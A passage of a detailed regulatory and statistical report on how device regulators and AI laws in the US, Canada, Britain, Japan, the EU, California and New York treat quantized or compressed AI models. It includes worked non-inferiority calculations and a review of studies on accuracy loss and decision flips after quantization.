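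Neither the guidance nor its two appendices mention quantization, pruning, distillation or compression in general. The agency says its list of suitable changes is incomplete, so the omission doesn't rule them out. It also says that suitable changes should be specific, testable and intended to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. Quantization can meet those conditions because the manufacturer can name the exact format and run the original and quantized models on the same images, and the change only has to maintain the device's accuracy.

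If the manufacturer quantizes a model to fit a new chip, the change belongs most naturally with compatible hardware. If the aim is to make the model faster on the same computer, the first category is closer, although the FDA illustrates that category only with re-training. Two questions in the appendix allow for either case. The FDA asks which parts of the model will change, giving "a certain set of coefficients" as an example, which could describe the weights. It then asks whether each of those changes requires re-training, so it evidently expects that some will not. Pruning whole layers or distilling a smaller model would alter the network's architecture, and the FDA asks manufacturers to justify each architectural change made as part of re-training.

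The example closest to compression is software that analyzes photographs of skin lesions. Under its plan, the manufacturer can extend the software to smartphones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer tests two new phones, finds performance statistically equivalent to the baseline, and releases the software for them without a new submission. Adding a thermographic camera or offering the software directly to patients would need a new submission, because the plan covers neither.

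A phone has less memory and computing power than a hospital workstation, so a developer might well quantize the model to make it fit. The FDA's example sets a standard for the camera and a minimum for overall performance but doesn't mention the phone's processor or the model's precision. A manufacturer would be safer listing quantization separately than arguing that it is just part of making the software compatible, since the FDA treats a change as covered only if the Description of Modifications specifies it.

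At a January 2025 webinar, an attendee asked FDA staff whether a plan could cover replacing a device's conventional algorithms with AI. Nicholas Petrick of the FDA called this "a little bit problematic," because the AI might need very different studies from those behind the original software. His answer suggests that quantization would be easier to include in a plan than distillation. Quantization largely avoids the problem because the original tests still apply to the quantized model. Distillation produces new weights, and the manufacturer may need new clinical data to validate them.

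### The imaging system that became 20% faster

The FDA's example of a faster device is the closest to the usual purpose of quantization. The device is a hypothetical optical imaging system sold with an imaging drug. Its AI model analyzes images in real time and highlights areas that may be cancerous for a clinician to examine further. The manufacturer's authorized plan lets it speed up lesion detection as long as sensitivity and specificity do not fall below a set level.

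The manufacturer retrains the model on images it collected and analyzed according to the protocol. The new version processes images 20% faster, and its performance in tests is statistically equivalent to the original's. FDA staff, who worked through the example at the webinar, concluded that the manufacturer could release the new version without a marketing submission if it documented the change in its quality system.

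The manufacturer needs a new submission for changes the plan does not cover, such as selling a version for use with a different dose of the drug. According to the written guidance, it would also need one to use a model based on data from patients outside the device's intended population.

The speed in this example came from re-training, not compression. The same acceptance criteria would suit a quantized model, because sensitivity and specificity mean the same thing however a manufacturer gains speed. But a manufacturer that rounded the weights to 8 bits under a plan that describes only re-training on new images would be outside the protocol, even if the model met those criteria. It would need a plan that lists quantization.

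The laboratory analyzer in the FDA's 2017 guidance also became 20% faster, and its manufacturer needed a new 510(k). The imaging company didn't, because it had agreed on the change and its tests with the FDA beforehand. A change in speed is just as significant under a plan, but the FDA reviews it earlier.

### Optional plans for significant changes

The guidance doesn't require manufacturers to propose a PCCP, and FDA staff called PCCPs a "fully optional mechanism." A manufacturer can instead file a new submission for each significant change. If a manufacturer does propose a plan, the FDA can decline to authorize it if it finds the plan inadequate.

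Plans also cover only changes that would otherwise need a submission. The FDA doesn't treat a change that wouldn't need one as a deviation from the plan.

Because of these limits, the scheme places strong controls on the particular changes a manufacturer has agreed to test under a plan, but it creates no general obligation to repeat a device's authorization tests after compression. Suppose the X-ray manufacturer has a plan for the 8-bit version, with strict tests in three groups of patients. It then decides to convert the model to 16 bits instead, and judges that conversion too minor to need a submission. The plan's tests don't apply to the 16-bit version, so the manufacturer can choose easier ones without breaking any rule, provided its judgment is correct.

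### How widely manufacturers use plans

Neither the December 2024 guidance nor the January 2025 webinar gives the number of devices with authorized plans. The FDA says only that most submissions with plans that it has reviewed were for devices using machine learning. Anyone counting authorized plans can check the FDA's letters of authorization, which should give a plan's title and version number. The agency also recommends that each device's public summary describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance a change must reach. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets, so an outsider might learn that a plan permits a software update without learning the number format.

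Before the guidance was final, manufacturers seldom reported re-training, the kind of update that the FDA had designed the plans for. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined the updates to AI devices that the FDA had authorized. Manufacturers reported re-training on new data for fewer than 2% of the devices, and new functions or marketing claims for nearly a quarter. In a case study of models that detect a collapsed lung, re-training on images from new hospitals improved performance there but reduced it at the original site. That result supports the FDA's advice to keep comparing a changed device with the original, and suggests that the comparison should include patients from the original sites.

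The study can't show how often manufacturers quantize their models. If a manufacturer considers quantization a minor change, it documents the change internally, so the change may never appear in a public record.

### Objections and replies

A company can obtain a first plan only through a marketing submission. At the FDA's webinar, staff said that a company would need another 510(k) to add a plan to a device already cleared. The final guidance does not allow first-time plans to use the Special 510(k), a streamlined route for changes to a manufacturer's own device. Jessica Paulsen of the FDA said that this route might not suit the amount of information in a new plan, but that manufacturers could use it to amend an existing one.

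This answer makes sense for a plan with several changes, but it gives little help to a company that wants to quantize a cleared device once. The company must file a submission to obtain the plan, so it might as well submit the quantized device instead. A plan saves work mainly when the manufacturer includes it in the original application or expects to make a series of changes.

Plans can also be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. A manufacturer might list 8-bit quantization and find a year later that a new 4-bit format works better on its hardware. It would generally need a new submission to add that format, because the FDA expects most amendments to a plan to be significant changes in themselves. The agency insists on detail because it has to find each listed change acceptable before the manufacturer makes it, and it can't do that for an undefined change. However, more comprehensive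 testing can support a broader set of changes, so a manufacturer could propose several number formats at the outset, each with its own tests, though a longer list would take more work to review.

A more serious objection is the risk to patients, because the manufacturer runs the tests, decides whether the device has passed and releases it before any FDA reviewer sees the results. The FDA can reply that it has already reviewed the methods and pass marks, and that the manufacturer must keep the evidence it would otherwise have submitted. An inspector can later compare that evidence with the plan. This protects patients better than letting the manufacturer decide privately that a change is minor, but it still depends on honest testing and on inspections that may come long after patients have begun to rely on the new version.

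An attendee from an ethics review board, which oversees research on people, asked whether studies to gather new clinical evidence under a plan would need an investigational device exemption. This exemption is the FDA's permission to test a device on patients when the risk is significant. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA said it would depend on the case, but most studies would probably not need one. He added that a change requiring such a study would probably be too significant for a plan.

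His answer implies that plans work best when a manufacturer can test a change at low risk, often on stored data. The manufacturer of an X-ray program can do this by running thousands of old images through the full-precision and quantized models and comparing every result. A device that converses with patients is harder to test this way because its reply affects what the patient says next. A stored conversation with the original model doesn't show how the patient would have responded to the quantized one.

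## Planned changes under other device regulators and general AI laws

Device regulators outside the US also require a new review when a change could affect a device's safety, but their thresholds differ, and some have no formal way to agree on tests in advance. General AI laws also cover models outside medicine, but their triggers are poorly suited to compression because they mostly depend on how much computing power went into training or on whether the model's abilities have changed.

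### Shared principles for change control plans

In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published five joint principles for PCCPs. According to MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2023), a plan should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based and transparent, and should consider the product's whole life. The regulators suggest that a plan include a way to detect a change that misses its performance criteria and then stop or reverse it. They also want changes to remain appropriate both individually and cumulatively.

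In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, added detail in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. It recommends acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound, clinically meaningful and appropriate to the risk. Like the FDA, the IMDRF also recommends that tests cover requirements the change might affect unintentionally. For a quantized chatbot, these could include refusing certain requests.

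Neither document is binding. IMDRF doesn't define which types of change belong in a plan, and it warns that some countries may not accept plans. A manufacturer whose plan for an 8-bit model is authorized in the US may therefore need a full review of the same model elsewhere.

### Canada's lower threshold

Canada's Medical Devices Regulations define a significant change as one that could reasonably be expected to affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This threshold looks lower than the FDA's for 510(k) devices, which covers changes that could *significantly* affect them. Health Canada's *Draft guidance on how to interpret ‘significant change’ of a medical device* (2024) explains that the Canadian definition applies to Class III and IV devices, the two highest of the country's four risk classes. Their manufacturers must apply to amend the device's license before making a significant change.

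One of Health Canada's examples resembles quantization. A company updates the model parameters of a phone app that detects skin cancer, which affects the app's sensitivity and specificity. Health Canada considers the update significant because it directly affects what the app does clinically. Quantization also changes a model's parameters, so a 4-bit version with measurably different sensitivity would probably be significant too, even if sensitivity improved.

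Health Canada also lists a change in a clinical chemistry analyzer's throughput as significant, whereas the FDA's view depends on how the analyzer gains speed.

In Canada, a software change is likely not significant if a risk assessment supports that conclusion, the manufacturer can verify the change with the same tests that Health Canada reviewed for the previous version, and the change doesn't require new validation. The second condition is similar to the re-benchmarking idea in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, because the manufacturer can't choose easier tests. A 16-bit version of the X-ray program might meet all three conditions. A 4-bit version probably wouldn't, since its manufacturer would need to validate it again on patient images.

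Health Canada also treats a change as significant if it alters a risk control measure or the likelihood of a hazard. If a chatbot's refusals count as risk controls, its maker would probably need a licence amendment before quantizing the model.

In Canada, a manufacturer can avoid a license amendment by listing the change in an authorized PCCP. Health Canada's *Pre-market guidance for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) describes much the same three parts of a PCCP as the FDA's guidance, and mentions plans for rolling back an update. The manufacturer must still apply for an amendment if, for example, the device's identifier changes. A company that sold its 8-bit program under a new model number could therefore need an amendment even if the PCCP covered the quantization.

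Quantization is harder to justify in a Canadian plan than in an American one. Health Canada says that a change is suitable when "pre-authorization addresses a known risk" and the benefits to patients remain. Its example is an update that prevents a model's performance from declining as patients or equipment change. A company that quantizes a model to save on hardware isn't addressing a risk to patients. It might have a better case if the full-precision model ran so slowly that it delayed urgent diagnoses.

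Health Canada's *Guidance documents on medical devices* lists current guidance on significant changes, dated March 31, 2026, and on machine learning, dated April 1, 2026. The examples above come from the earlier drafts, but the new versions seem unlikely to make quantization easier. NSF's *New Health Canada Guidance Documents for Medical Devices Published (March/April 2026)* (2026) describes a stricter application of existing requirements, with more software changes affecting the license.

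### Great Britain's draft law

In Great Britain, manufacturers have to assess how significant each update is and consider whether to reapply for approval, according to the MHRA's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment*, last reviewed in August 2022. Approved bodies, which are organizations the MHRA designates to certify devices, approve most devices above the lowest risk class. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 do not yet provide for PCCPs, and there is no formal guidance on what counts as a significant change to an AI device.

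The government plans to change this through draft regulations announced on May 8, 2026 (MHRA, 2026). Under the draft, an approved body could approve a manufacturer's PCCP, and changes within the PCCP's scope would not need full recertification (Latham & Watkins, *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*). Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* presents the plans as a remedy for long-standing difficulties with software updates. The government proposed to adopt the regulations in December 2026 and bring them into force in June 2027, with transition periods (McAdams, 2026).

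MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* gives some idea of how people in the field would apply such plans. At the workshop, on February 11, 2026, regulators, clinicians, companies and academics tried out a draft flowchart for identifying significant changes. The flowchart starts with the device's intended purpose, then covers changes to the product or model and their impact. Delegates concluded that technical details alone can't determine whether a change is significant, because that also depends on how clinicians use the device and how the change affects patients. The report records their views, not MHRA policy.

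One of the workshop's cases was a National Health Service tool that uses a language model to summarize patient records. Delegates thought a plan could probably cover refinements to the tool's prompts, but usually not a switch to a different version of its foundation model. Quantization is somewhere between the two, because it alters far more of the system than a new prompt does, but the 4-bit weights still come from the same trained model.

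Workshop delegates also wanted plans to exclude any change that the manufacturer can't monitor adequately. An omission from a summary, for example, is hard to notice unless someone checks the original record. The delegates pointed out that a language model may give different outputs for the same input, so a test that expects identical answers before and after a change won't work. Testers would have to measure how often each version omits or invents something important.

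They also disliked relying on a fixed set of benchmark cases, which becomes less representative as a device's use changes. But they recognized that replacing the cases changes the reference point for later tests. This is less of a problem for quantization if the manufacturer keeps the full-precision model and can run it on the new cases too.

The MHRA's wider policy favors plans of this kind. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of an independent commission on AI regulation in healthcare. The MHRA also supports regulating devices throughout their lives. But until the new regulations take effect, a British manufacturer that wants to quantize a certified model has to rely on the general duty to assess whether a change is significant.

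### Japan's advance confirmation of changes

Japan created a legal route for planned changes before the US did. A 2019 amendment to its Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act, in force since September 2020, lets a manufacturer ask the authorities to confirm a plan for changing an approved device. Once they confirm the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes by submitting a notification instead of applying for a new approval. Officials call the scheme IDATEN, short for Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice.

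Manufacturers in Japan notify regulators before each release, whereas the FDA may not hear of a change made under a PCCP until the manufacturer's next submission. Japanese regulators would therefore have a chance to ask about a 4-bit model before it was used with any patient.

Although the scheme's name refers to improvement, a plan to quantize a model could presumably qualify if it specified the format, the tests and the performance the new version must reach. Without a confirmed plan, a manufacturer would have to decide whether quantization was a minor change, which needs only a notification, or one that needs approval.

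### Two tests for one device in the EU

An AI device in the European Union comes under both the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, and the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Each law has its own test for changes.

The MDR uses the term "significant change" mainly for legacy devices, which manufacturers certified under the older directives and can keep selling until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Under Article 120, they can no longer do so if the device's design or intended purpose changes significantly. In guidance revised in May 2023, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group treats a changed algorithm as an indication of a significant change. A manufacturer could argue that quantization changes only the numbers the algorithm uses, not the algorithm itself, but if that argument failed, it would have to certify the whole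 device under the MDR's stricter rules.

For devices certified under the MDR itself, how closely a change is reviewed depends largely on the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law. A notified body, the EU counterpart of a British approved body, examines the technical documentation of each of the highest-risk devices. Under section 4.10 of Annex IX, it must then approve any change that could affect the device's safety and performance. For most moderate-risk devices, it examines the documentation of only a sample. The manufacturer must report substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers, so a change to a single model may receive less attention.

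Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* already asked in 2023 how the manufacturer of a constantly training model can be certain that a change isn't "substantial" or "significant," and suggested PCCPs as a possible answer. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding such plans to the MDR as part of a wider reform.

The AI Act allows for planned changes. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or modifies its intended purpose.

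One of those requirements is an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Suppose the instructions for the X-ray program state a sensitivity of 90%, and an unplanned 4-bit conversion reduces it to 87%. The program would no longer perform as declared, so the conversion looks like a substantial modification. If sensitivity stays at 90% but several patients' results flip, the provider could argue that the program still complies. As with the FDA's 2017 guidance, the provider has to test the quantized model before classifying the change. The Act's recital 128 is worded more cautiously and refers to changes that *may* affect compliance.

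It is less clear how far the exemption for planned changes extends. The second part of Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. A quantized X-ray program doesn't learn in use, so the exemption doesn't clearly cover it. But Article 3(23), which defines a substantial modification, has no such limit. A provider that planned the quantization and had it assessed at the outset could argue that the change was never a substantial modification and so needed no exemption.

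*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) describes the AI Act and the FDA's plans as following the same concept, in which changes that stay within an agreed protocol need no new approval. It includes adaptations of a model's architecture among the acceptable changes. The paper is mainly about re-training, but this broad reading would cover quantization as well. It also notes that the AI Act doesn't specify what counts as an increase or deterioration in performance, so the manufacturer would have to set those limits.

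Even on the broad reading, an advance plan for a device could only remove the need for a second assessment under the AI Act. The manufacturer would still need the notified body's approval wherever the MDR requires it. The two laws will be more consistent if the Commission's proposal for the MDR is adopted.

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until August 2, 2028 at the latest, as part of a package of amendments. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (May 2026) reported that manufacturers would get extra time but would still have to comply with both laws.

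### Compressing a general-purpose model in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind popular chatbots. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A company that compresses another developer's model may become the provider of a new model. If the original developer compresses the model, the question is whether its earlier safety evaluation is still adequate.

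Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission chose this as an indicative threshold for modifications likely to change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Quantization uses far less compute than the one-third threshold. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and running it takes about two. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts the threshold at 2.1 × 10²⁴. Running 128 calibration samples of 2,048 tokens each through the model takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than one 50-millionth of the threshold. Even quantization-aware training on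 10 billion tokens would use only about one five-hundredth of it. A company could therefore badly damage a model's refusals by rounding its weights without becoming its provider under this test.

If the original developer quantizes the model, the guidelines generally treat the result as part of the same model's life cycle, because it comes from the same large pre-training run. The developer's duties continue throughout that life cycle, but for most general-purpose models they concern documentation and copyright. Providers must evaluate a model for safety only if it has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

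Developers of these models can show that they comply by following the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code prepares a report for each model explaining why its systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined. One of the Code's examples is a material change in what the model can do, what it tends to do, or what tools and access it has.

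"Propensities" is the most useful term in these general laws for dealing with compression, because a 4-bit model may comply with more requests for help with a weapon without gaining any new capability. The Code's examples of such changes include further post-training, additional tools and more computing power at the time of use. Quantization isn't among them, but the wording is broad enough to include it. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the developer has to finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change.

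Here too, the developer may have no reason to suspect a change until it runs the tests. The Code partly addresses this with lighter evaluations at trigger points that developers define themselves. A developer could make every new number format a trigger point, but the Code doesn't require it to.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A 4-bit copy of a frontier model is still a frontier model despite its smaller file, because the definition depends on the computing power used in training.

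Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't mention quantization or define how much modification is substantial, but these large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Two companies could therefore both follow the law even if one counted every 4-bit release as a substantial modification and the other counted none.

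The scope of the assessments is also narrow. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons. If a quantized model gave individual patients worse advice about their medicines, the harm would ordinarily fall outside this definition.

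New York's RAISE Act came closer to naming compression. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, or one distilled from such a model at a cost above $5 million. Without the distillation clause, a developer could have transferred much of a large model's ability to a smaller one that fell outside the definition. Quantization doesn't create this loophole, because the quantized model is still the product of the original training run.

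Even for models it covered, the 2025 text of New York's act set no specific test for a compressed version, though it required developers to review their safety protocols every year in light of changes to their models' capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York developers will probably face the same uncertainty over what counts as a substantial modification.

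### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the same change, converting a released model to 4-bit weights without further training. The model is the X-ray program for the device rules and the language model behind a chatbot for the general AI laws. None of the triggers mentions quantization, so the last column is an inference from the wording of each rule.

| Rule and date | Trigger for a new review or evaluation | Who decides first | Can tests be agreed in advance? | Likely result for 4-bit quantization |
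|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 510(k) devices (guidance 2017, PCCP law 2022) | Change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Manufacturer | Yes, in a PCCP | New 510(k) if diagnoses could change significantly, unless a plan covers it |
| Canada, Class III and IV devices (drafts 2024 and 2025, updated 2026) | Change could reasonably be expected to affect safety or effectiveness | Manufacturer | Yes, in a PCCP | License amendment likely; a plan may not suit a change made only to cut costs |
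| Great Britain, current rules (guidance 2022) | Significant change | Manufacturer | Not formally | Uncertain; possible new approval |
| Great Britain, draft regulations (May 2026) | Significant change outside an approved plan | Manufacturer, within limits set by the approved body | Yes, in a PCCP | No full recertification if the plan covers it |
| Japan, IDATEN (2020) | Change to an approved device that is more than minor | Manufacturer | Yes, in a confirmed plan | Notification if the plan covers it; otherwise approval is likely |
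| EU MDR, highest-risk devices (2021) | Change could affect safety and performance | Manufacturer, then notified body | Not formally; proposed in December 2025 | Notified body's approval likely |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (device rules delayed) | Unplanned change that affects compliance or modifies intended purpose | Provider | Yes, though the exemption in Article 43(4) mentions only systems that keep learning | New assessment if unplanned and accuracy falls below the declared level |
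| EU guidelines on general-purpose models (July 2025) | Another company's modification uses over a third of the original training compute | Company making the change | No | Not covered |
| EU Code of Practice, systemic-risk models (July 2025) | Material change that undermines the case for acceptable risk | Developer | Developer sets its own trigger points | Covered if propensities change materially, but no automatic test |
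| California SB 53 (January 2026) | New or substantially modified frontier model | Developer | Large developers publish their own criteria | Depends on the developer's criteria |
| New York RAISE Act (as passed June 2025) | Annual review of the safety protocol | Developer | No | No specific duty to test again |

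## Clinical accuracy after quantization and how to test it

Most device rules require manufacturers to assess whether a change could affect a device's performance, so a manufacturer that quantizes its model will usually want to report that performance is unchanged. No test on a finite number of patients can establish that exactly, so the claim has to mean that any loss is probably smaller than some stated amount.

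### Testing for sameness

An ordinary significance test assumes that two versions of a model perform equally well, then measures the evidence against that assumption. Weak evidence against it doesn't show that it is true. Small studies produce weak evidence, so a manufacturer could "find no difference" simply by testing few patients.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the quantized model is worse by at least the non-inferiority margin unless the manufacturer has enough evidence to reject that. The tester calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity, which is roughly the range of true changes compatible with the data. The model passes if the loss at the worst end of the interval is smaller than the margin.

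An equivalence test limits gains as well as losses, so the whole interval must lie within the margin on both sides of zero. This makes sense when a rise would also be unwelcome, for example if the device then flagged far more scans for a radiologist to check.

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used such a margin to compare screening with an AI second reader to screening by human readers. The margin was fixed in advance at five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. That would be generous for comparing two versions of the same model. If the original detects 90% of cancers, a five-point loss means 15 missed cancers per 100 instead of 10.

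The manufacturer has to test specificity as well as sensitivity, because rounding that raises most scores would increase sensitivity but lower specificity.

### A worked example

Suppose the manufacturer of the X-ray program runs the full-precision and quantized versions on the same 1,000 patients with confirmed pneumonia:

| | Quantized version detects it | Quantized version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
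| Original detects it | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Original misses it | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity falls from 90% to 89.5%. The uncertainty in that half-point loss depends on the 55 patients whose results flipped. If L is the number of detections lost, G the number gained and n the number of patients, then:

change = (G − L) / n

95% interval = change ± 1.96 × √(L + G − (G − L)² / n) / n

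The square root here is about 7.41, so the interval extends 1.45 points on either side of the half-point loss, from a loss of 1.95 points to a gain of 0.95. The quantized model just meets a margin of two points. It would have failed if it had missed one more of the patients the original detected, because the interval would have reached a loss of 2.07 points. Even if the true loss is exactly half a point, a repeat of the study on another 1,000 patients would fail nearly half the time, so a manufacturer that wants a dependable result needs more patients.

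Running both versions on the same patients makes the test much more precise. If the manufacturer had tested each version on a separate group of 1,000 and found the same two sensitivities, the interval would have reached a loss of about 3.2 points.

McNemar's test is the usual significance test for paired results like these. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, explains that the test uses only the pairs on which the two versions differ, and checks whether those pairs split more unevenly than chance would explain. For 30 losses and 25 gains, the p-value is about 0.5, so the test finds no significant difference.

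A manufacturer that relies on statistical significance can release a quantized model that may be much less sensitive than the original and reject one that is only slightly less sensitive. In a study of 100 patients with pneumonia, the quantized version might lose six detections and gain one. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, yet the confidence interval extends to a loss of ten percentage points. In a study of 10,000 patients, the quantized version might lose 300 detections and gain 250. That difference is significant, with a p-value of 0.03, but the loss is almost certainly below one percentage point.

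This mistake occurs in published work on quantized medical models. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) converted a model that detects malaria in blood smears to 8 bits. They compared the original and quantized versions on unfamiliar images of white blood cells using McNemar's test, and described the resulting p-value of 0.0918 as proof of statistical equivalence. That p-value shows only that the evidence of a difference fell short of the usual standard. On the main malaria test set, accuracy fell from 98.01% to 97.90%, so the quantized model might well have passed a non-inferiority test there.

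### Flips within the margin

A non-inferiority test partly accounts for flips, because a larger L + G widens the interval. If the quantized X-ray program had lost 80 detections and gained 75, the net loss would still be half a point, but the interval would reach a loss of 2.9 points and the program would fail. A larger study narrows the interval. With 800 losses and 750 gains among 10,000 patients, it reaches a loss of only 1.3 points, so the program passes even though 1,550 patients get a different result. A manufacturer or regulator that wants to limit flips therefore has to set a separate limit.

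It is debatable whether they should. For the population as a whole, exchanging 30 detections for 25 others makes little difference. Many of the flipped cases were close calls, and re-training a model flips cases too. But the version the regulator reviewed would have detected pneumonia in those 30 patients. Flips can also confuse a doctor who compares a patient's scans over time, since a new result may come from the new number format rather than a change in the patient.

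*Accuracy is Not All You Need* drew attention to flips in language models in 2024, and later work has found them in image models whose accuracy passes a formal equivalence test. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, an 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of the original model's decisions on 7,854 everyday photographs. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 points because the conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. The confidence interval lay well inside a margin of one point. The other flips, about 100, replaced one wrong answer with another. The classifier chose among 1,000 categories, so a device that answers only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" may flip less often.

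The same study repeated the conversion with a different sample of 256 calibration images. The two 8-bit versions disagreed with each other on 3.44% of the photographs, nearly as often as either disagreed with the original. A manufacturer that repeats an approved conversion with new calibration data therefore has a new model to test, even if the software and settings are the same.

Testers can detect many flips with a small set of images. Before any conversion, the study selected the 200 images on which each original model had the narrowest margin between its top two answers. Decisions flipped on at least one of these images in each of the 40 image-model conversions that changed 0.5% or more of decisions on the full test set, and on none of them in the conversions that changed no decisions. Such a set can warn testers that a conversion has changed decisions, but it can't measure sensitivity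 because testers choose its images for being close calls.

### Small losses over successive updates

The FDA advises comparing each new version with the original as well as its predecessor. Comparing it only with its predecessor can miss small losses that add up. Suppose a manufacturer makes six updates, each of which truly lowers sensitivity by half a percentage point. It tests each version against the previous one on 4,000 patients with pneumonia, using a two-point margin. If results flip at the same rate as in the worked example, each update has about a 98% chance of passing, and there is about an 89% chance that all six pass, even though sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 87%.

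Comparing the model with the original would probably have stopped this. After the fourth update, the true loss is two points, which equals the margin. A non-inferiority test with a 95% interval passes a model with that loss only about 2.5% of the time.

Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated several policies for approving updates to medical software. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not control the rate of wrong approvals. Two policies limited bio-creep by controlling that rate, and they still approved most of the beneficial updates.

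Every test also carries some risk of passing a bad update. If a manufacturer proposes ten updates that would each lose two points, and tests them on separate groups of patients, there is about a 22% chance that at least one passes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that methods for controlling this accumulated error had assumed that the patient data stays statistically the same. Hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change, so the assumption may fail over a device's lifetime.

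### Medical images and heart recordings

Several studies have found almost no loss of accuracy at 8 bits. *Post-Training Quantization for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), later published in a journal as *MedPTQ*, tested seven types of model that outline anatomical structures in three-dimensional scans. Across three datasets, the overlap between the models' outlines and the reference outlines hardly changed. In *An Edge AI Approach for Low-Power, Real-Time Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, 8-bit and 32-bit models for detecting an irregular heart rhythm performed almost identically. The 8-bit model was 97.9% accurate on sequences of 25 heartbeat intervals and more accurate on longer ones.

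On chest X-rays, the result was similar at 8 bits, but performance clearly fell at 4 bits. *TeleZK-FL*, which describes a system for monitoring patients remotely, reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.878 at full precision, 0.877 at 8 bits and 0.821 at 4 bits. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

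Even 8-bit conversion can worsen a model's performance on mammograms. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) trained four types of model to classify breast abnormalities as malignant or benign, training each type three times. The table gives average results before and after conversion to 8 bits. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are malignant.

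| Model | Accuracy | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% → 66.5% | 0.800 → 0.751 | 66.9 → 63.0 |
| VGG-16-BN | 72.4% → 70.3% | 0.784 → 0.768 | 65.7 → 62.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5% → 68.5% | 0.784 → 0.721 | 65.1 → 51.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 71.7% → 65.3% | 0.772 → 0.732 | 61.3 → 23.7 |

Wide ResNet-50 lost only one point of accuracy, but its F1 score fell by almost 14 points, probably because it missed many more malignant cases. A manufacturer can sometimes recover lost sensitivity by lowering the threshold for flagging a case. That would only partly help here, because the fall in AUC means the model became worse at telling malignant from benign cases across thresholds overall. These were research models with modest accuracy even before quantization, so the losses may not carry over to commercial products.

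Kotla and Gomez also looked for a check that doesn't require expert diagnoses, which small clinics often lack. They compared the probabilities that the original and 8-bit versions of each model gave for each image. When these differed sharply, the 8-bit ResNet-50 was right about 30% of the time and the original about 70%. The gap was much smaller for Wide ResNet-50, where the 8-bit version was right 45% of the time and the original 52%. Clinics can therefore use this check to find doubtful images, but they still need an expert to judge which version is right.

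The quantization method can matter as much as the number of bits. *Hybrid and advanced convolution techniques* reports results for two quantized versions of a classifier for electrocardiograms (ECGs). Dynamic quantization, which typically recalculates the range of activations for each input, gave about 98.5% accuracy. Full 8-bit quantization, which typically fixes that range in advance, gave about 92%. The two versions used almost the same amount of memory.

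### Medical language models

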